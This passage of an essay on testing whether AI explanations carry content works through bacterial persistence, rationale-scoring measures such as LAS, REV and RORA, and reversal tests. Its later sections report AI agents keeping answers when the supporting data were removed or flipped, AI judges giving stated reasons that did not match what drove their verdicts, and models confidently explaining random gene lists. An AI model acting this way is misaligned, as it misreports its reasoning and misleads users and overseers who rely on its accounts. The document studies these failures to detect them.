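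The tester has to know that the substitute term is invented. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants were as impressed by the made-up word "dryholysis" as by real jargon, so a reader who doesn't know that "drellance" is invented might find it informative.

### Four what-if questions

The answer about growth supports at least four predictions about experiments the microbiologist has not described. To keep the test fair, the tester should write down how each prediction follows from the text and note any assumption the text leaves out.

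**What if the drug stays in the flask for longer?** Suppose that a fraction α of the cells have stopped growing. Let k be the rate at which the drug kills growing cells, and k′ the much lower rate at which it kills the others. The share of cells still alive at time t is then

S(t) = (1 − α)e^(−kt) + αe^(−k′t),

which is the model that Balaban and colleagues give, with the signs of the rates changed. If the drug kills only growing cells, k′ is zero. For example, suppose that one cell in 10,000 has stopped growing and the drug cuts the number of growing cells tenfold every half hour. After two hours, the two groups are about the same size. The number of survivors falls steeply until then and soon levels off, whereas a population made up entirely of growing cells would shrink by another factor of 10,000 in the next two hours.

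Microbiologists see this two-phase curve so often that they treat it as the hallmark of persistence. In *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) found curves with two or more phases when they treated the gut bacterium *E. coli* with ampicillin or ciprofloxacin, two common antibiotics. But the curve is weak evidence for the explanation, because it also flattens if the drug breaks down over time or some cells stick to the walls of the flask.

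If someone regrows the survivors and treats them again, the drug should kill their descendants just as it killed the original culture, because the descendants are mostly growing. This prediction depends on an unstated assumption that the survivors stopped growing without any inherited change. *Ampicillin-treated Lactococcus lactis MG1363 populations contain persisters* reports this experiment on a bacterium used to make cheese. Cells that had survived 48 hours of ampicillin produced cultures that again died in two phases, so the survivors were not resistant mutants.

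If a culture starves before it is given antibiotics, its cells stop growing, so more of them should survive. In the *Lactococcus* experiments, the estimated share of persisters was 7.6% in cultures that had run out of nutrients and 0.32% in growing ones. *Existence of log-phase Escherichia coli persisters* (Svenningsen et al., 2021) found that starving bacteria for one hour raised their survival under antibiotics for days.

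*Antibiotic-persistent bacterial cells exhibiting low-level ROS are eradicated by ROS-independent membrane disruption* (ROS stands for reactive oxygen species) reports that when *E. coli* cultures had stopped growing, all the cells survived ampicillin and three other drugs. The paper classes this as tolerance instead of persistence, since persistence by definition involves only part of a population. The answer about growth predicts total survival if starvation stops every cell from growing, but the word "persistence" would have led the microbiologist to expect only some cells to survive.

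With ciprofloxacin, by contrast, the share of cells that survived was roughly 10,000 times the share in growing cultures, which fits the prediction. But the drug still killed about 90% of a culture that was no longer growing, so it seems to be false that ciprofloxacin kills only growing cells.

Doubling the dose may kill the growing cells sooner, but it should not remove cells that the drug can't kill. *Persisters—as elusive as ever* describes survival levelling off as the concentration rises, as it does over time. This plateau appears only well above the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from multiplying. Balaban and colleagues also describe cases where the antibiotic itself makes some cells stop growing, and a higher dose sometimes kills fewer cells.

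All four predictions broadly hold. The answer about growth is therefore informative to anyone who starts from the plain description, because it rules out alternatives such as resistant mutants, whose descendants would also have been resistant. But the microbiologist could have made three of these predictions from the definition of persistence, and probably the one about starvation too, since starvation is the most common known trigger. To find out whether the explanation adds anything to the name, she needs a prediction that follows from the explanation but not from the definition.

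### Writing down a result that the text rules out

Feynman pointed out that a pupil who doubts that energy makes the toy dog move has no way to continue the discussion. He preferred his father's style of answer, that the toy moves because the sun is shining, because the sun grew the plants that fed the person who wound the spring. A child can argue with this answer, and Feynman himself offered a counterexample, the tides, which sunlight does not drive.

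"They show persistence" rules out the death of every cell, but so does the plain description, and a result only counts in the test if the description leaves it open. The answer about growth rules out such a result, because it implies that no cell growing when the drug arrived should survive. The name is compatible with any history, since a cell that survives and regrows is a persister whether or not it was growing beforehand.

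The idea that survivors are cells that had stopped growing dates to 1944, when Joseph Bigger named them "persisters". *Eradication of Drug-Tolerant Mycobacterium tuberculosis 2022* quotes his belief that they were in "a dormant, non-dividing phase". Researchers struggled to check this directly because survivors are rare, typically between one cell in a thousand and one in a million, and nobody knows in advance which cells to watch.

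Umetani and colleagues dealt with this by filming more than a million *E. coli* cells in tiny chambers before, during and after treatment. In one experiment, they exposed about 380,000 cells from a growing culture to ampicillin, and six survived and multiplied again. All six had been growing and dividing before they were exposed to the drug. They had divided about 2.4 times an hour, compared with 2.3 for cells that died, though six survivors are too few to exclude a modest difference. Some survivors stopped growing during exposure, while others continued to grow and divide in a distorted shape.

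*Survival of ampicillin-treated uropathogenic Escherichia coli is independent of single-cell growth rates* reports a similar result for a strain that infects the urinary tract. Of 24 cells that survived ampicillin, 20 had been growing and dividing normally. Their descendants burst when they were exposed to the drug again, so resistance can't explain why the original cells survived.

The original explanation is still partly right. Umetani and colleagues took cells from cultures that had run out of nutrients and let them regrow for a few hours before treatment. Most of the cells that survived ampicillin had not resumed growing. With ciprofloxacin, every survivor whose history they could trace had been growing. *Stress History Establishes a Transient Tolerant State That Shapes Antibiotic Survival* suggests a weaker version, because the few survivors in its growing cultures had slowed before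 treatment without stopping. This version does not fit the urinary strain, where survival was unrelated to growth rate.

The explanation "A few of the cells have stopped growing, and the drug kills only growing cells" is therefore false as a general account, though it is not empty. A tester could tell from the text alone that it had content, but needed the films to learn that it was partly false. Neither the text nor the films could show how a model had arrived at the answer.

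### Text that circles the point

AI-written text often has no single term to remove. In *The orbital argumentation of AI writing*, writing scholar John Gallagher uses "orbital argumentation" to mean prose that circles a subject without addressing it. He complains that AI summaries mention "insights" without stating them, and that their sentences look fine when skimmed but do not connect when read closely.

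The tests also work on this kind of writing if the tester applies them one sentence at a time. For example, a summary might contain the sentence "The study provides important insights into how bacteria survive treatment." Removing "important insights" leaves only the subject of the study. Nobody could use the sentence to answer any of the four questions about the flask, and it would fit a study that found the opposite. If every sentence in a paragraph is like this, the tester can stop there.

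Gallagher's account is an essayist's impression rather than a measurement. His documented examples are maps. In August 2025 he asked GPT-5 for a map of Illinois with labelled cities, and it produced a rectangular state with the cities in roughly the right places. He suspects written arguments have similar defects that are harder to see. Newer models may make such errors less often. He also points out that people write this way, for instance students who have not done the reading.

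### How the tests mislead

The most serious problem with the rewriting test is that a model can pass it by adding information. A capable model asked to rephrase "They show persistence" without the key word may well produce the answer about growth, which would pass even though the original is empty. Feynman also added information when he replaced "the soles of your shoes wear out because of friction" with an account of bumps in the sidewalk that grab pieces of leather and pull them off. Whoever does the rewriting should mark every fact that the original lacks, and the tester should treat a version with additions as a new explanation.

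A model can also supply detail that sounds like a mechanism. The sentence "Stress-response pathways reprogramme a subset of cells into a protected state" avoids the word "persistence" and appears to describe parts and a process. But it does not identify a pathway, so an experimenter could disable one after another without contradicting it. If it specified the stress response controlled by RpoS, a regulatory protein in *E. coli*, then a strain with defective RpoS should have no persisters. Umetani and colleagues found persisters in such a strain.

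Asking a model to defend its answer does not help much. Colangelo and Galli warn in an *EMBO Reports* essay that language models can defend a hypothesis and its opposite with equal eloquence. This does not make either defence empty, since two opposing explanations can each make firm predictions. A better test is to keep the text fixed and change the result. If the sentence about stress-response pathways would serve equally well whether starvation raised or lowered survival, it explains neither outcome.

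The tests can also be unfair to experts, who often give very short answers. In *"Science" as Curiosity-Stopper*, Yudkowsky argues that "Electricity!" does not explain why a light bulb turns on, because someone who has learned only that word can't predict whether the bulb will brighten or fade. A commenter replied that a teacher who says the word is citing the studies and laws they consider relevant. Either description can be accurate, depending on whether the person answering could use those laws.

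Suppose the microbiologist shows her flask to a colleague, who says "carry-over from the overnight culture". A newcomer would learn nothing from this, and replacing "carry-over" with an invented word would make it meaningless. But the colleague means that some cells stopped growing when the previous day's culture ran out of food, and had not started again when she added the drug. If so, fewer cells should survive when she dilutes the culture and lets it grow longer before treatment. Balaban and colleagues list too short a period of regrowth as a common pitfall for this reason.

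The fair way to judge such an answer is to ask one follow-up question, such as what would happen after another few hours of growth, and assess the reply. A tester can do the same with a model, but the reply may be a new explanation that wasn't part of the first answer. The tester should save the first answer, test the longer answer that includes the reply separately, and have the model commit to a prediction before it receives any result, as a scored forecast would also require.

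## Measuring whether an explanation only restates the answer

Rewriting a paragraph by hand takes a few minutes, which is too slow for comparing thousands of explanations. Since 2020, language model researchers have tried to score automatically whether an explanation adds anything. They call a text that supports an answer a "rationale", and they mostly work with quiz questions that have known answers. The simplest kind of empty rationale for a quiz question repeats the answer.

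### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers used to score a model's rationale mainly by counting the phrases it shared with a human-written one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed giving the rationale to an observer instead (*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, 2020). The observer sees a question and predicts which answer the model gave, once without the rationale and once with it. Simulatability is how well the observer predicts the model's answer, and a useful rationale should improve it.

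A rationale that simply states the model's answer would improve it too. To detect this leakage, Hase and colleagues hide the question and check whether the observer can predict the answer from the rationale alone. They then calculate the average gain in the observer's accuracy separately for rationales that leak and rationales that do not, and give the two averages equal weight:

LAS = ½(G₁ + G₀),

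where LAS is leakage-adjusted simulatability, G₁ is the average gain from leaking rationales and G₀ is the average gain from the others.

Suppose a model writes 100 rationales and 90 of them leak. For those 90 questions, the observer predicts 54 answers correctly without the rationales and 81 with them, a gain of 30 percentage points. For the other 10 questions, correct predictions fall from 6 to 3, a loss of 30 points. Overall, correct predictions rise from 60 to 84, a raw gain of 24 points that makes the rationales look helpful. But the LAS is ½(30 − 30) = 0, because the loss on the rationales that did not give the answer away cancels the gain on those that did.

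Hase and colleagues found a similar contrast on a set of common-sense questions, using the language model T5 as the observer. The observer predicted 92.3% of answers with one model's rationales and 90.1% with human-written rationales. The LAS was 14.7 points for the human-written rationales and −1.3 for the model's, which is not clearly different from zero. They also asked crowd workers to rate rationales from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale leaked the answer.

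Good rationales often leak the answer because they point to only one. For example, someone who reads that a powder contains a carbonate, which releases gas in acid, can guess that the question was about fizzing. By T5's estimate, about 85% of human-written rationales leaked on one set of questions and 97% on another. LAS therefore does not penalize leakage, so an empty rationale still adds to G₁ if it gives the answer to an observer who would otherwise have guessed wrong. One question asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The rationale "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" earned +1, the highest possible score for a single rationale, although it does little more than restate the answer, exhaustion.

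A high LAS is also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Models that wrote a rationale to support a given answer scored higher than models that wrote one from the question alone.

### REV and the vacuous rationale

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) compare each rationale with a vacuous one, b, which combines the question and its answer into a statement without adding a reason. They credit the rationale only for what it adds to b. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

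Chen and colleagues measure this addition as usable information, also called V-information. In standard information theory, an encrypted message carries information about its contents even if nobody can decode it. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of models, V, can extract. This suits explanations, because what they convey also depends on what the reader knows. The usable information that rationales R carry about answers Y, beyond the vacuous rationales B, is

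I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B).

Each H is the lowest average surprise that a model in V can achieve when predicting the answers. If the model assigns an answer probability p, the surprise is −log p, which is zero when p = 1 and grows as p shrinks.

For a single rationale r that supports an answer y, the score is

REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y).

Here g′ and g are evaluators, two versions of T5 that Chen and colleagues trained to predict answers. The evaluator g′ takes only b as input and assigns y the probability g′[b](y), while g takes both r and b and assigns y the probability g[r, b](y). The first term measures how unexpected the answer is without the rationale, and the second subtracts how unexpected it remains with the rationale.

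Although b contains the answer, g′ has to predict it without the question, which could have been about the refrigerator, the mushrooms or their freshness. Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 50%. If a rationale about cold slowing the growth of mould raises this to 90%, then REV = ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.59. A copy of b leaves the probability at 50% and scores 0. A rationale that recommends a sunny windowsill might lower it to 20% and score ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.92.

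Chen and colleagues tested this on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with detailed human-written rationales. Vacuous rationales scored high on LAS and on a similar measure called RQ (rationale quality), but low on REV. They also paired 250 answers with sentences that contained the right word but explained nothing. For a question about how dogs communicate, the sentence was "Bark is covering." These sentences averaged 0.26 on REV, compared with 1.14 for the human-written rationales.

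Crowd workers then judged four kinds of rationale for 230 questions and ranked them in the same order as REV, while LAS and RQ reversed the bottom two. In a separate test on 250 rationales from GPT-3, REV's scores matched people's judgements of whether a rationale supported its answer 80% of the time. LAS and RQ gave positive scores to only 35% and 23% of these rationales, and scored more than half of them at zero. This comparison favours REV, but it tested only whether a rationale supports an answer, which is a lower standard than whether it adds something to it.

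A rationale that only restates the answer can still get a high REV score. Asked what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day, a model answered "get tired", with the rationale that "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". This rationale scored 1.36, well above the average of 0.79 for human-written rationales in ECQA. Repeating the answer may have helped the evaluator pick out the right words in b.

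REV can also be high for a wrong answer. When researchers added noise to its input, the model answered the housework question with "backache", which it described as being "unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line". This rationale had a REV of 1.33. Of two larger models, GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's rationales had the higher average REV, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

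### RORA and leakage in the baseline

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, traced part of the problem to the vacuous rationale. If b gives the answer away, g′ gives that answer a probability close to 1, so even a good rationale can add almost nothing. REV can never exceed −log g′[b](y), so if g′ gives the answer a probability of 98%, even a perfect rationale scores no more than about 0.02. This happens easily with true-or-false questions. The vacuous rationale "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" shows that the answer was "True", so a reader who has seen it does not need to know that people can ride horses.

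Jiang and colleagues therefore use the question alone as the baseline and try to discount the parts of the rationale that leak the answer. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a small, simple model to predict answers from the rationales alone, and find the words it relies on across the whole dataset. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so it depends on giveaways such as "The answer is True".
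2. Blank out those words, and have T5 fill the gaps once for each possible answer. One version may then say "The answer is True" and another "The answer is False", while the facts about horses stay mostly the same.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, each still paired with the correct answer, and penalise it for relying on anything whose connection with the answer changes between versions.
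4. Give this evaluator the question x and the original rationale r, and compute log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the second probability comes from a model that sees only the question.

Deleting the words that reveal the answer would not work, because the gaps they leave can reveal it too. In English, for example, a gap before the main verb may show that the missing word was a negation.

The table gives average scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. Scores are comparable only within a column.

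| Text used as the rationale | LAS | RQ | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | 0.138 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.406 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.131 | 0.376 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.406 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

A good measure should give similar, high scores to the top two rows and low scores to the bottom two, and only RORA does. REV scores the bare answer highest. LAS is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaked, leaving no cases for calculating G₀.

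REV did better on ECQA, where it scored the human-written rationales well above the empty ones, as RORA did. But Jiang and colleagues found that merely restating the question scored 0.436 on REV, above the average for human-written rationales on either dataset. REV's evaluators are not given the question separately, so repeating it adds information.

RORA's scores for individual rationales correlated with people's ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but it still accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. RORA also ranked the rationales of four language models in the same order as people did. However, RQ produced the same ranking even though it gives high scores to bare answers, so this test is easy to pass.

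Whoever runs RORA must choose its settings, including the strength of the penalty in the third step. A very strong penalty pushes all the scores towards zero, so a low score does not always mean a rationale is empty. Like REV, RORA does not check whether the rationale is true.

### Newer measures

A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still presents REV as a way to measure new information in an explanation. Some recent work does without its baseline. For example, *Chart-RVR* (2025) scores a model's reasoning about a chart by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

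Δ log P = log P(y | x, a) − log P(y | x),

where x is the chart and a is the reasoning. Reasoning that only stated the correct answer could score very well on this formula. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a related quantity, pointwise mutual information, to estimate how much a piece of reasoning adds.

*ExCritique* (2026) masks the answer options in an explanation before measuring how strongly the rest supports the model's choice. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a strong model's reasoning helps another model, and withdraws the credit when a detector finds the answer in the text passed on. Its detectors scored from 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 means no missed leaks and no false alarms. Masking works least well against relabelling, because it can miss a synonym for the answer.

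A simpler method is to ask a language model what the text adds. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists everything in a rationale that differs in meaning from the statement it supports, and a rationale counts as uninformative if the list is empty. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) has a model rate from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge a rationale provides beyond the claim being examined. Both methods need little computation and no training, but the model could easily count "a highly corrosive environment" as new information about a rusting nail. Under the first method, a single irrelevant fact would also be enough for a rationale to pass.

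*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for texts that describe what a model's internal activity represents. An explanation gets credit only for information beyond the topic shared with a deliberately similar case. If the original passage is about one person lending another a book, an explanation that mentions the lending scores zero unless it also identifies who lent the book to whom.

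*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows why any such measure needs an empty explanation as a control. Language models had to predict a classifier's output, such as whether it had labelled a biography "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon". Half of the classifier's labels in the test were wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models given no explanation scored above 70%, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations raised the scores only slightly.

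Earlier researchers had replaced the labels with codes such as "Class_0" to make the observers depend on the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that consisted only of the label's real name. It beat every genuine method in its category, because the observer learned from it that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". They recommend including a control like this whenever the labels are hidden. The observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

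Length may also distort the scores. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in rationales and their average length across seven datasets. This evidence is weak because five of the seven information values are within 0.005 of zero, and the correlation depends mostly on the other two. Comparing a rationale with an uninformative text of similar length is still sensible.

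### Adapting the measures to scientific explanations

LAS, REV and RORA all measure whether a text helps someone predict the answer to the question it addresses. But with a scientific why-question, there is usually nothing to predict. Someone who asks why nails rust faster by the sea already knows that they do, so an explanation can't help them predict it. The tester has to replace the answer y with a held-out outcome from another case, such as whether an inland nail rusts faster when sprayed with salt water than with fresh water.

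The baseline has to change as well. Instead of b, the forecaster should start from the description baseline, which contains the facts of the case and the planned experiment but no explanation. In the symbols of the working definition, the score becomes

log P(O | D, X) − log P(O | D),

where O is the outcome that occurs, D the description and X the explanation. Suppose that a forecaster who knows little chemistry gives a 60% chance that the salt-sprayed nail will rust faster, and that it does.

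| Explanation of rusting by the sea | Forecast with the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Salt speeds up rusting | 95% | 0.46 |
| Coastal environments are highly corrosive to iron | 60% | 0 |
| Sea air contains more oxygen | 20% | −1.10 |

The empty explanation scores zero and the false one scores below zero. The experiment determines the outcome here, whereas REV takes y from the model's own answer. REV can't separate the two faults in the same way, because a false rationale can strongly support a wrong answer. Testing an explanation against one outcome is not enough, since a false explanation may predict it correctly by chance.

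The vacuous rationale is still useful as a control. If adding "nails rust faster by the sea because of the effect of being by the sea" changes the forecasts, the forecaster is responding to something other than content, such as length or a confident tone.

REV and RORA also depend on trained evaluators. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on about 7,600 questions from ECQA, each with a human-written rationale, but most scientific problems have no comparable collection. A person or a general-purpose language model can make the forecasts instead. However, a forecaster who already knows that salt speeds up rusting can predict the result without the explanation, so even a good explanation will seem to add nothing. Poché and colleagues recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks for this reason.

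Finally, the explainer must not know the result. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models that could see the answer to a problem were 20.8 percentage points more likely, in matched comparisons, to state it within the first fifth of their reasoning. An explainer who has seen what happened to the inland nail can likewise include the result in the explanation. If the explainer has not seen it, a sentence such as "salt water would also make an inland nail rust faster" is a prediction and should count in the explanation's favour.

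## Checking whether the explanation follows the evidence

In everyday use, the user nearly always tells the system the result when asking for an explanation, and the reversal test makes use of this. The tester asks the system to explain the real result, then starts a fresh session and asks the same question with only the result reversed. If the system explains both just as readily, its ability to explain the real one shows very little.

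In experiments, for example, starving bacteria before antibiotic treatment raises their survival. A tester could ask a model to explain why this happens and, separately, why starvation lowers their survival. The model might answer the first question by saying that the starved cells have stopped growing, and the second by saying that they lack the energy to repair the damage. Both explanations sound reasonable to anyone who has not seen the experiment.

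The tester must ask the two questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees both can spot the contradiction. The tester should ask each question several times, since answers vary between runs. The instructions should let the model reply that the result looks wrong or that it has no explanation.

### Adler and the metal plate

In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, Karl Popper (1962) traces his version of this complaint to 1919, when he was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler work with children in Vienna. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told him about a case that did not seem to fit, and Adler easily analysed it in those terms, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part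 of that experience.

Popper then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory can also explain both, the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper came to see it as a weakness that these theories always fitted, though their admirers thought it a great strength. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would seem to shift slightly outwards during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, that would have counted strongly against the theory.

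Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, and that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. He thought that much of what Adler and Freud said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology, and he did not conclude that Adler was wrong.

*Fake Explanations*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, tells a similar story about physics students. Their instructor shows them a square metal plate beside a hot radiator. They touch it and find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. When asked why, some suggest air currents and others suggest strange metals in the plate, but nobody says "I don't know" or "This seems impossible". The instructor had turned the plate round just before they came in. Yudkowsky also imagines a student who stammers something about heat conduction. Most people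 would give the same answer if the near side were warm, so the phrase, as this student uses it, fits either result.

*Anonymous_Coward comments on Fake Explanations* objects that heat conduction is a well-understood mechanism with equations that anyone can test. That is true of the theory. Heat flows from hotter places to colder ones, so once a plate has stood by a radiator for a while, the near side should be warmer. A student who only stammered the words "heat conduction" could not have predicted anything, but one who used the theory would have noticed that it contradicted what he felt, and might have guessed that someone had moved the plate. He could then have predicted that the pattern would reverse if everyone waited.

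### The reasoning in probabilities

Suppose an experiment has two possible outcomes. A flexible hypothesis F gives each a probability of 0.5, and a bolder hypothesis B gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1. Observing an outcome O multiplies the odds of B against F by P(O | B) / P(O | F), which works like Λ, the ratio for convincing text.

F gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, which makes it what Yudkowsky calls a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy. B gives 0.9 to the outcome it favours and 0.1 to the other. If the favoured outcome occurs, the odds of B against F are multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give B about 64%. If the other outcome occurs, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and B falls to about 17%.

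A bold prediction does not by itself give B an advantage, because if F is correct, the factor in favour of B averages 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. A single success is modest evidence, with a factor of 1.8. But if B's favoured outcome occurs in nine out of ten independent experiments, the combined factor is 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40.

Explaining an outcome afterwards is different from giving it a probability beforehand. A weather forecaster who gave rain a 90% chance can still explain a dry day by saying the front stalled. So a system that explains both a result and its opposite has not necessarily treated them as equally likely. The tester should also compare how confident the system is in each case, and check whether it calls one result surprising and whether one explanation needs extra assumptions.

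For the system as a whole, Λ is the share of real results that it explains convincingly divided by the share of reversed results that it explains convincingly. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the second share directly by running the whole procedure on cases where the thing claimed is absent. They trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who asked investigators to check that a property is absent where it should be.

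The reversed cases need as many attempts as the real ones. In an illustration by Kamitani and Shirakawa, a spurious result has a 2% chance of looking convincing on one attempt. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and keeps the best, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A convincing result can then raise the odds that the finding is real by a factor of at most 3, down from 50. Regenerating an explanation until it sounds right weakens the evidence in the same way.

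### Reversing the data

A tester can also reverse the data instead of a sentence describing them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with AI research agents, language models that plan and run experiments or analyses through tools. The agents answered multiple-choice questions using files that record how active each gene is in individual cells. For one question, they had to choose which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data for each question.

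- In the null version, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The evidence is the same, so the answer should be too.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence, here by deleting PECAM1. The agent should change its answer or report that the data cannot settle the question.
- In the flipped version, they made the data support another option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The answer should become PAX7.

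To verify the edits, they chose a statistic for each question in advance. For the tendon question, the statistic was a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support whichever gene has the largest difference. They recalculated the statistic on every file and kept a version only if the statistic had changed, or stayed the same, as intended. They also passed every file, including the originals, through the same program, because an agent had once discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

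Zhang and Li argue that nobody can establish from a single run whether an answer came from the data. For any run on the original data, however careful it looks, one can describe two agents that would both produce it, with the same code, outputs and answer. On flipped data, the first agent would change its answer and the second would not. A grader who has seen only the original run must give both agents the same score, even though only the first follows the evidence. A careful run may still be useful evidence, since agents that analyse data carefully may also be more likely to follow them, but reading one run or one explanation can't settle the question.

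They therefore define evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA, over all three of the versions in which the evidence should matter. Let a(E), a(W) and a(F) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and flipped data, c the correct answer and c′ the answer that the flipped data support. Then

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent reports that the data cannot decide), and a(F) = c′].

On the tendon question, all 16 runs were correct with the original data, but only three met the other two conditions. Eleven runs still answered PECAM1 on both the withdrawn and the flipped data. In one of them, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the file and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

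The main results come from 18 questions, with three runs of each model on each version of the data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed flipped data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
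| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

On average, the Claude agents answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. Null edits changed their answers no more often than repeating the run did, so random variation can't explain the gap. When the evidence was missing, the agents said so in 35% of runs, and in most of those they still gave their original answer. Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from runs where it changed its answer after data was withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

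To find out why agents ignored flipped data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents could then no longer answer from memory, and their accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed the flipped data rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents had evidently been able to analyse the data before, but their prior knowledge of the genes had interfered. Hiding the names also removes other clues, so this may not be the whole explanation.

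Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled from the supplied data, and for four of those the data did not support the official answer. With so few questions, the estimates for individual models are rough. For instance, the 95% interval for how often Opus follows flipped data runs from 39% to 80%. Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems, where agents had little relevant knowledge to rely on. The main difficulty there seemed to be doing the analysis precisely enough.

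The benchmark's scoring hid the problem because it always used the original answer key, so a run that followed the flipped data nearly always scored below one that ignored them. An AI judge that read the agent's analysis had the same fault, giving the run that followed the data the higher score only 12% of the time. Adding an instruction that matching the key was not enough raised this to 83%. Letting agents answer that the data were insufficient also helped, cutting the credit they received on withdrawn data from 77% to 31%, though it made much less difference on flipped data. Agents never chose this option when the data were intact.

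### Explaining random genes and swapped labels

Other researchers have tested whether models will write explanations for patterns that do not exist. Biologists often end an experiment with a list of genes and want to know what they have in common. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2024), Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues asked five models to name the shared function of such lists and to justify the name. Some lists were real, and others were genes picked at random. The researchers instructed the models to reply "System of unrelated proteins" if they had no confidence in any name. GPT-4 declined to name a function for 87% of the random lists and expressed high or medium confidence in 98% of its analyses of real ones. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct confidently named functions for random lists.

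Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, got a much worse result from GPT-4o. They started with 4,146 lists of genes known to share a function and asked for up to five possible functions for each. They then replaced the genes with random ones in stages. GPT-4o produced nearly the maximum number of functions at every stage, and its average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the real lists to 0.69 for completely random ones. Tan and colleagues used a different model and a modified version of Hu and colleagues' prompt, and either change could account for the difference. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at recognising a random list.

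Tan and colleagues also tested the explanations. They converted each proposed function and a description of each gene into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then checked whether the genes on the list matched the function better than other genes did. Of the functions proposed for real lists, 83.2% passed, compared with 6.4% for random lists. The test can catch an explanation that does not fit its genes, even when the model is confident. It is less suited to catching relabelling, because a phrase that only summarises what the gene descriptions have in common would pass easily.

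An explanation can also change when it should stay the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had AI judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software. They kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels identifying the source of each. Judges saw correct labels, swapped labels, an official-looking but uninformative badge, or no label. Their verdicts and stated reasons shifted with these cues. Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the reasons changed when the verdict stayed the same, which a check of verdicts alone would miss. The shifts were much smaller when judges had to write down their evidence, with supporting passages, before stating a preference. The judges misreported why they chose as they did, giving reasons about the summaries when the labels had made the difference.

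### What reversal can show about one explanation

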